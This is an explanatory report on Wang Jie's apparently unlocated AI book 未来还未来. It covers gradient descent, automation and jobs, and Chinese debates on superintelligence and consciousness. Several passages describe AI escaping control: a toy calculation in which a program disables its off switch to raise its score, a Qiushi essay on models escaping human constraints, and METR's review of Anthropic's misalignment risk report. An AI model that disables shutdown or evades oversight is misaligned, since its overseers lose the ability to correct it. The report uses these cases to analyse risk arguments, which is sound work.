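# Wang Jie's book 未来还未来 on artificial intelligence

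## The author, the book and its Chinese readers

未来还未来 (roughly, "The Future Has Not Yet Come") is a book on artificial intelligence attributed to Wang Jie. Searches found neither its text nor any catalogue record or review, so its authorship, publisher, date, contents and reception are all unconfirmed. The most likely author is 汪诘, a Chinese popular-science writer who published at least two books in that field in 2022. Other Chinese names are also spelled Wang Jie in the Latin alphabet, so the match is probable at best.

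汪 (2022) also discusses artificial intelligence in another book, *临近* (roughly, "Approaching"), a collection of his science articles that he was fairly pleased with. Hunan Science and Technology Press published the 236-page paperback-sized volume in June of that year, at 40 yuan. One article deals with how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence. Others explain blockchain and bitcoin, turbulence, neutrinos, virtual particles and parallel universes. According to the summary, these subjects were brought together because the public was already interested in them and because most of the articles look towards the future. The summary also says that the book pays attention to scientific method and ways of thinking as well as facts. The shared interest in the future is not evidence that *临近* and *未来还未来* have any essays in common.

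His other book of that year, *寻秘自然* (汪, 2022), is an illustrated account of eight scientific puzzles, including the origin of life, ball lightning, reversals of the Earth's magnetic field and fast radio bursts. The Posts and Telecom Press published it in November with support from China's National Publication Fund. Like *未来还未来*, it discusses turbulence.

The missing publication date of 未来还未来 matters because the book could have appeared before or after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Mackenzie (2023), in *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧*, wrote that many users thought ChatGPT had not only passed the Turing test but made it obsolete. (Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A machine passes if it can converse with people and convince them that it is human.) A writer working before the release could have known about programs that translated text or recognised images, and about earlier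 text generators, but not about the public's reaction to ChatGPT. The essay in 临近 predates the release by about five months.

A podcast under the same Chinese name later covered the subject. On 2 August 2023, 汪诘谈科学精神 released a 33-minute episode titled *我仿佛回到了 1997 年,AI 打开新世界* (roughly, "It is as if I were back in 1997: AI opens up a new world"). The title sounds enthusiastic, but it doesn't show what the host argued, and the shared name isn't enough to establish whether he also wrote the books.

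Any discussion of where such technology might lead requires three terms. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing Go or recognising faces. Human-level AI can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. Chinese writers often call the first two 弱人工智能 ("weak AI") and 强人工智能 ("strong AI"). In *AI對人類構成深遠風險* (2023), a radio interview published by the Taiwan FactCheck Center (台灣事實查核中心), the information-management professor 孔令傑 used the same two terms. He classed the AI of that year as weak, with "a brain but no hands or feet", and thought strong AI was still some time away.

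## How machines learn and what automation does to jobs

The text of 未来还未来 was not available for this report, so the book's explanation of machine learning and its predictions about jobs are unknown. But the basic method of machine learning is well established, and researchers have begun to measure how much paid work AI can do.

### Learning from examples

Machine learning means building a program by adjusting its numbers to fit examples, instead of writing its rules by hand. For instance, nobody can write a full set of rules for telling faces apart, but collecting photographs labeled with names is fairly easy.

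A model with one adjustable number, w, is enough to show how training works. Suppose the model predicts y = w·x, and the only example is x = 2, y = 6. The right value of w is 3. If training starts at w = 1, the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16.

The gradient is the rate at which the squared error changes as w changes, and it shows which way to move w. Here it is 2(wx − y)x = 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger w would reduce the error. Training multiplies the gradient by a small step size, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from w, which moves w from 1 to 1.8. Then it repeats the calculation.

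| Steps taken | w | Prediction for x = 2 | Squared error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.75 | −3.46 |

Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to 3, and after ten steps w is about 2.99. With a step size of 0.125, w would reach 3 in one step. With a step size of 0.3, it would jump to 5.8, then back to −0.92, and move further from 3 with each step.

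The example also shows a limit on what such a program can learn. With a second data point, x = 1, y = 5, the rule y = x + 4 fits both points exactly, but training can't find it because the model can only multiply x by w. The best it can do is w = 3.4, which gets both answers wrong. If a designer adds a second adjustable number, b, making the model y = w·x + b, the same procedure can reach w = 1 and b = 4.

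Even a perfect fit doesn't prove that the program has found the right rule. The curve y = x² − 2x + 6 also passes through both points, but at x = 10 it gives 86, while y = x + 4 gives 14. Two examples aren't enough to tell which is correct, so developers test a model on examples that they kept out of its training.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start with the same kind of training on a vastly larger scale. They have billions of adjustable numbers, and the examples are passages of text. The right answer is the next word (or piece of a word) in the passage, so nobody has to label the examples. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Describing a chatbot as a store of texts that it looks up is therefore a simplification. The small model above keeps only w after training, not the examples, although large models can reproduce some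 passages from their training data.

This part of a popular book on AI should age fairly well. *Hello, AI* (2026), an introductory textbook from Shanghai Jiao Tong University (上海交通大学) that requires no programming knowledge, says in its introduction that the principles it covers will hold for several years, while its details about particular models and products will go out of date.

### Automation and employment

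The textbook is itself a case of automation, in a field close to Wang Jie's. The AI model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the text and drew the diagrams on 2 September 2026, the day of the model's public release. The book has fourteen chapters, six essays on special topics and a glossary of 110 terms. Another model produced the illustrations from Claude's prompts. Zhu Yanmin (朱燕民), the professor responsible for checking the book, reviewed it and still teaches the course. The automation may not have taken work from any writer, since the university might never have hired one.

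Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, a broader measure of what AI can do. It tests AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of actions on a computer, on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent tested in October 2025 scored 2.5%.

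Even a high score would not mean that AI could take over the same share of jobs. A freelance project starts with a brief and ends with a finished product, while an employee may also spend much of the week finding out what a client wants or dealing with colleagues.

A gain in one task does not always carry over fully to the final product. Writing code, for instance, is only one stage in making software. Someone must still decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks, so faster coding can just lengthen the queue for review.

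Job displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring because machines do the work. It is harder to measure because employment also changes for other reasons. For example, higher interest rates can reduce hiring.

AI can also reduce hiring without taking over whole jobs. Existing staff may do more work with its help, or employers may delay hiring because they expect the technology to improve.

A fall in hiring is easy to miss because nobody is laid off. It is likely to hit people looking for a first job hardest. Asia Society's podcast episode *Two Years into the AI Boom* (January 2025) already covered how university students were choosing careers, along with the risks and opportunities AI creates in the job market.

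The effect on workers in China could be larger or smaller than in other countries, because China has a different mix of industries and its employers face different wages and labour laws.

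## Whether superintelligence is possible and whether it is dangerous

It is unknown whether 未来还未来 treats superintelligence as possible or dangerous, or whether it bases either view on machines' lack of consciousness. Other Chinese writers have published arguments about these questions, and several of their claims are now old enough to test.

Whether superintelligence is possible and whether it is dangerous are separate questions, since machines could outdo people at nearly everything and remain harmless, and a far weaker system could still do great damage. But people have discussed them together from the start. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing's remark of 1951: "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do". Turing then asked where that would leave people. Part of his worry was that they would feel humbled even if they kept control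 of the power switch. The humanities scholar Yu Hai (于海) raised the same theme in Wenhui Bao's round table of 18 July 2017, two months after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Ke Jie. He placed that defeat in a series of blows to human dignity, after those dealt by Copernicus, Marx and Freud, and added that existing AI could still do rather little.

### Whether machines could surpass people

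Wilks traces the idea of superintelligence back at least to the "ultraintelligent machine", which the mathematician I.J. Good described in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks would also be better at designing machines, and its successors could improve on it in turn. This explains how progress might speed up once such a machine exists, but not how anyone would build the first one. Ability also need not grow without limit, even if each machine improves on the last. If one redesign raises ability by 50%, the next by 25%, the next by 12.5% and so on, the total levels off at about 2.4 times the starting point.

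Wei Hui (危辉), a computer scientist at Fudan University, made the sceptical case in a July 2017 lecture published by Wenhui Bao (2017). He listed the goals that the field had missed. Turing had expected a program to pass his test by 2000, researchers in the 1960s had looked forward to robot secretaries, and Japan's "fifth-generation" computer project had failed. Wei also thought that the successes were narrower than they looked. Go suited AlphaGo because the board is tidy, the rules are explicit and there are masses of recorded games. His own test case was an old school puzzle that asks how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage with 10 heads and 30 legs. He said a computer could solve the equations at once (five of each) but would certainly break down if given the puzzle in words.

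Chatbots now solve such puzzles routinely. Wei's point about Go has held up better, and a result in geometry is a harder test of it. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

The conjecture is about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while arranging them as two equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. A large grid of unit squares gives almost two pairs per point. Erdős found that with well-chosen spacing, the number of pairs per point grows without limit as the grid gets larger, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially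 better, but the model proved that some can.

The model had no archive of past solutions to copy, so the disproof is evidence against the idea that programs succeed only where people have already left many worked examples of the same problem. But proofs, like Go, follow explicit rules, and others can check the result. The disproof does not show how well a model would do where nobody can settle whether its answer is right.

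METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks a wider range of work. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising roughly tenfold in a year. If that continued, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in less than two years.

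The trend may not continue, and a model with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. If a project needs four independent tasks in a row, each at the limit where the model succeeds half the time, the model will complete all four only about 6% of the time, unless someone catches and repairs its errors. METR also found that models are improving at work that is hard to score, but a trend in software doesn't show that other kinds of intellectual work will follow.

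The philosopher Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰), also at Fudan, raises a different objection. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), he criticises what he calls the continuity view, in which narrow AI leads to general AI and then to superintelligence. He compares AI's actual history to a rock that has cracked but not quite split. One crack is the change from tool to agent, and another would come when a superintelligent agent became a knower in its own right.

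Ordinary engineering seems able to bring about the first of these changes, since companies already sell agents. The second matters less here, because if superintelligence means performance at tasks, a machine could qualify whether or not philosophers agreed to call it a knower. Yang's objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that we know what superintelligence would be like than to doubt that it can exist.

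Yang does not doubt that himself. His new book, *Artificial Superintelligence: Risks and Responses*, finds a solid scientific foundation for three routes to superintelligence, according to *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a notice from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where he is a researcher. The routes are general intelligence, embodied intelligence (AI that learns by acting in the physical world) and interactive intelligence, which the notice does not define. The notice gives no date or probability for any of them. Yang's earlier article on popular science writing, *人工智能科普及其问题* (2024), sorted accounts of AI into scientific, science-fictional and poetic ones. The book adds accounts shaped by the media, and argues that superintelligence is turning from something people imagine into a practical problem.

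### The argument from consciousness

A common reply is that machines feel nothing, so they can't really surpass or threaten us. In *人工意识* (2025), an article for general readers, the Peking University computer scientist Lin Zuoquan (林作铨) gives a common definition of consciousness: awareness of oneself and one's surroundings, together with subjective experience, such as the sourness of a lemon, which no physical description fully conveys. Lin reports that in surveys most of the public thought chatbots were conscious, while most experts did not.

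Yu Hai used the argument in 2017 against Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Homo Deus*. Harari had told an audience in Beijing that organic humans would gradually come to an end, and that people now alive would see inorganic humans move to Mars. In a reply to an engineer's question, printed in Wenhui Bao, Yu agreed with Harari that machines so far had intelligence without consciousness. But he argued that inorganic humans could end organic ones only if they were conscious, and that Harari had therefore contradicted himself.

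Yu conceded that people could apparently hand all their intellectual work to AI. So he was using consciousness to deny that machines could replace us, not that they could outperform us at most tasks. For that he needed a further premise, that only a conscious being can pursue a goal well enough to endanger people who stand in its way.

A simple calculation shows why that premise needs its own argument. Suppose a program earns one point for each day it keeps a machine running, over 100 days, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the program off after day 10. If it does nothing, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 points. If it can disable the switch by giving up 2 points, its expected score is 98. A program that picks the higher expected score will disable the switch. It does not fear death, and it would do the same without being conscious. Having a "goal" here means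 only choosing actions by how far they advance some outcome, as chess programs have done for decades.

The same confusion can appear in warnings about AI. At the 2017 forum, the scientist Lin Longnian (林龙年) said that a conscious robot would do its utmost to survive if its makers had made survival its goal. A robot with that goal would do so even if it were not conscious. Wang Xingfu (2023), in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问*, asks whether an AI with human-like consciousness, and without our physical limits on memory and endurance, might displace humanity from its dominant position. Better memory and unlimited endurance would be advantages for an unconscious AI too.

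Yu did offer reasons that might fill the gap. One is that machines may learn what people like, whether *Hamlet* or *红楼梦* (*Dream of the Red Chamber*), but cannot understand why they like it, let alone understand faith. Even if that is true, a machine might predict people's responses without sharing their feelings, as an angler can catch a fish without knowing how the bait tastes to it. Yu would need to show that such prediction always fails where it matters, and he did not try to.

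He also argued that algorithms might outdo most people, whose habits are largely routine, but never the few discoverers and creators who set the rules for algorithms. The unit distance result counts against this, because an AI model overturned a conjecture by Erdős, one of the most inventive mathematicians of the twentieth century. One could reply that Erdős still chose the question, and that posing good questions may be harder to automate than answering them. Even so, a machine could do serious harm without outthinking every genius.

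Yu thought it was too early to tell whether people could one day build consciousness into machines. Some philosophers think it is possible in principle. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, draw on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causes and its effects on behaviour and other mental states. On this view, anything that plays the role of pain is pain, much as anything that keeps time is a clock, whether it uses springs or quartz. If different materials can play the same role, silicon could in principle support consciousness. Critics reply that a perfect copy of the role might still lack the experience, and no accepted test settles the matter.

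Wang and Ma, who teach at Xiamen University, also argue that general AI of the ChatGPT kind is impossible in principle. They are more willing to accept machine consciousness than general ability in machines, which is almost the reverse of Yu's position. This contrast is another sign that the two questions need separate answers.

### Danger without malice

In Yang Qingfeng's account, superintelligence could be dangerous without having feelings or wishing us ill. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, he sees the greatest threat in its "autonomous logic." He also argues that even after value alignment has succeeded in matching an AI's goals to human values, a system pursuing human goals without limit could bring about a "civilizational reset."

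The designer of the program with the off switch could add a penalty for disabling the switch, and any penalty above 7 points would change the program's choice. But the designer has to think of the switch beforehand, and a far more capable system would have many more options than its designers could list.

The second half is harder to accept as it stands. Yang is right that alignment could end badly if it means carrying out the goals people state, because people leave a great deal unsaid. But if it means acting on what people would want after seeing the consequences, a system that reset civilisation against their wishes would not be aligned. His remedy, a compact of mutual benefit between humans and superintelligence in place of a relation of master and servant, has a similar difficulty. A compact only helps if the stronger party keeps it, and we would have to solve much of the alignment problem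 before we could trust a system to do that. Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳), a philosopher who recommends the book, acknowledges that every strategy has shortcomings and may fail.

Wenhui Bao (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, once thought AI risk remote but now thought it serious and fairly near. Hinton still called the idea of stopping development naive. In the same article, Liang Zheng (梁正) of Tsinghua University described the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators can't foresee a technology's effects before it arrives, and by the time they can see them, acting is often too late or too expensive. Liang took some comfort from the history of cars, which had brakes before they sold in large numbers and were still gaining safety features such as airbags a century later. He admitted that AI was moving much faster. The comparison is also limited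 because engineers could learn from car crashes that each killed very few people, while a failure involving superintelligence might kill a large share of humanity.

The most detailed recent evidence is about existing models. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

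This is good news, but it will soon be out of date. If the models are safe because they are weak, and the length of task they can manage is doubling every 3.6 months, a judgement about July's models is a poor guide to those of the following July. METR did not find that the risk was already high, or say what level of ability would make it high.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, the runaway version of Good's argument, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay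 is good evidence that such fears have become respectable in Beijing but much weaker evidence that they are correct, and it doesn't commit the government to any particular policy.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), makes the best case for expecting a slower course. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is a reason for caution about METR's 27 hours and the unit distance result.

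If the three researchers are right, societies will have longer to prepare. They want societies to use that time to reform institutions and build resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence. But their argument is about how AI spreads through an economy, so it is less reassuring about harm that starts inside an AI company, where staff can connect a new model to important systems long before most other organisations have decided whether to buy it.
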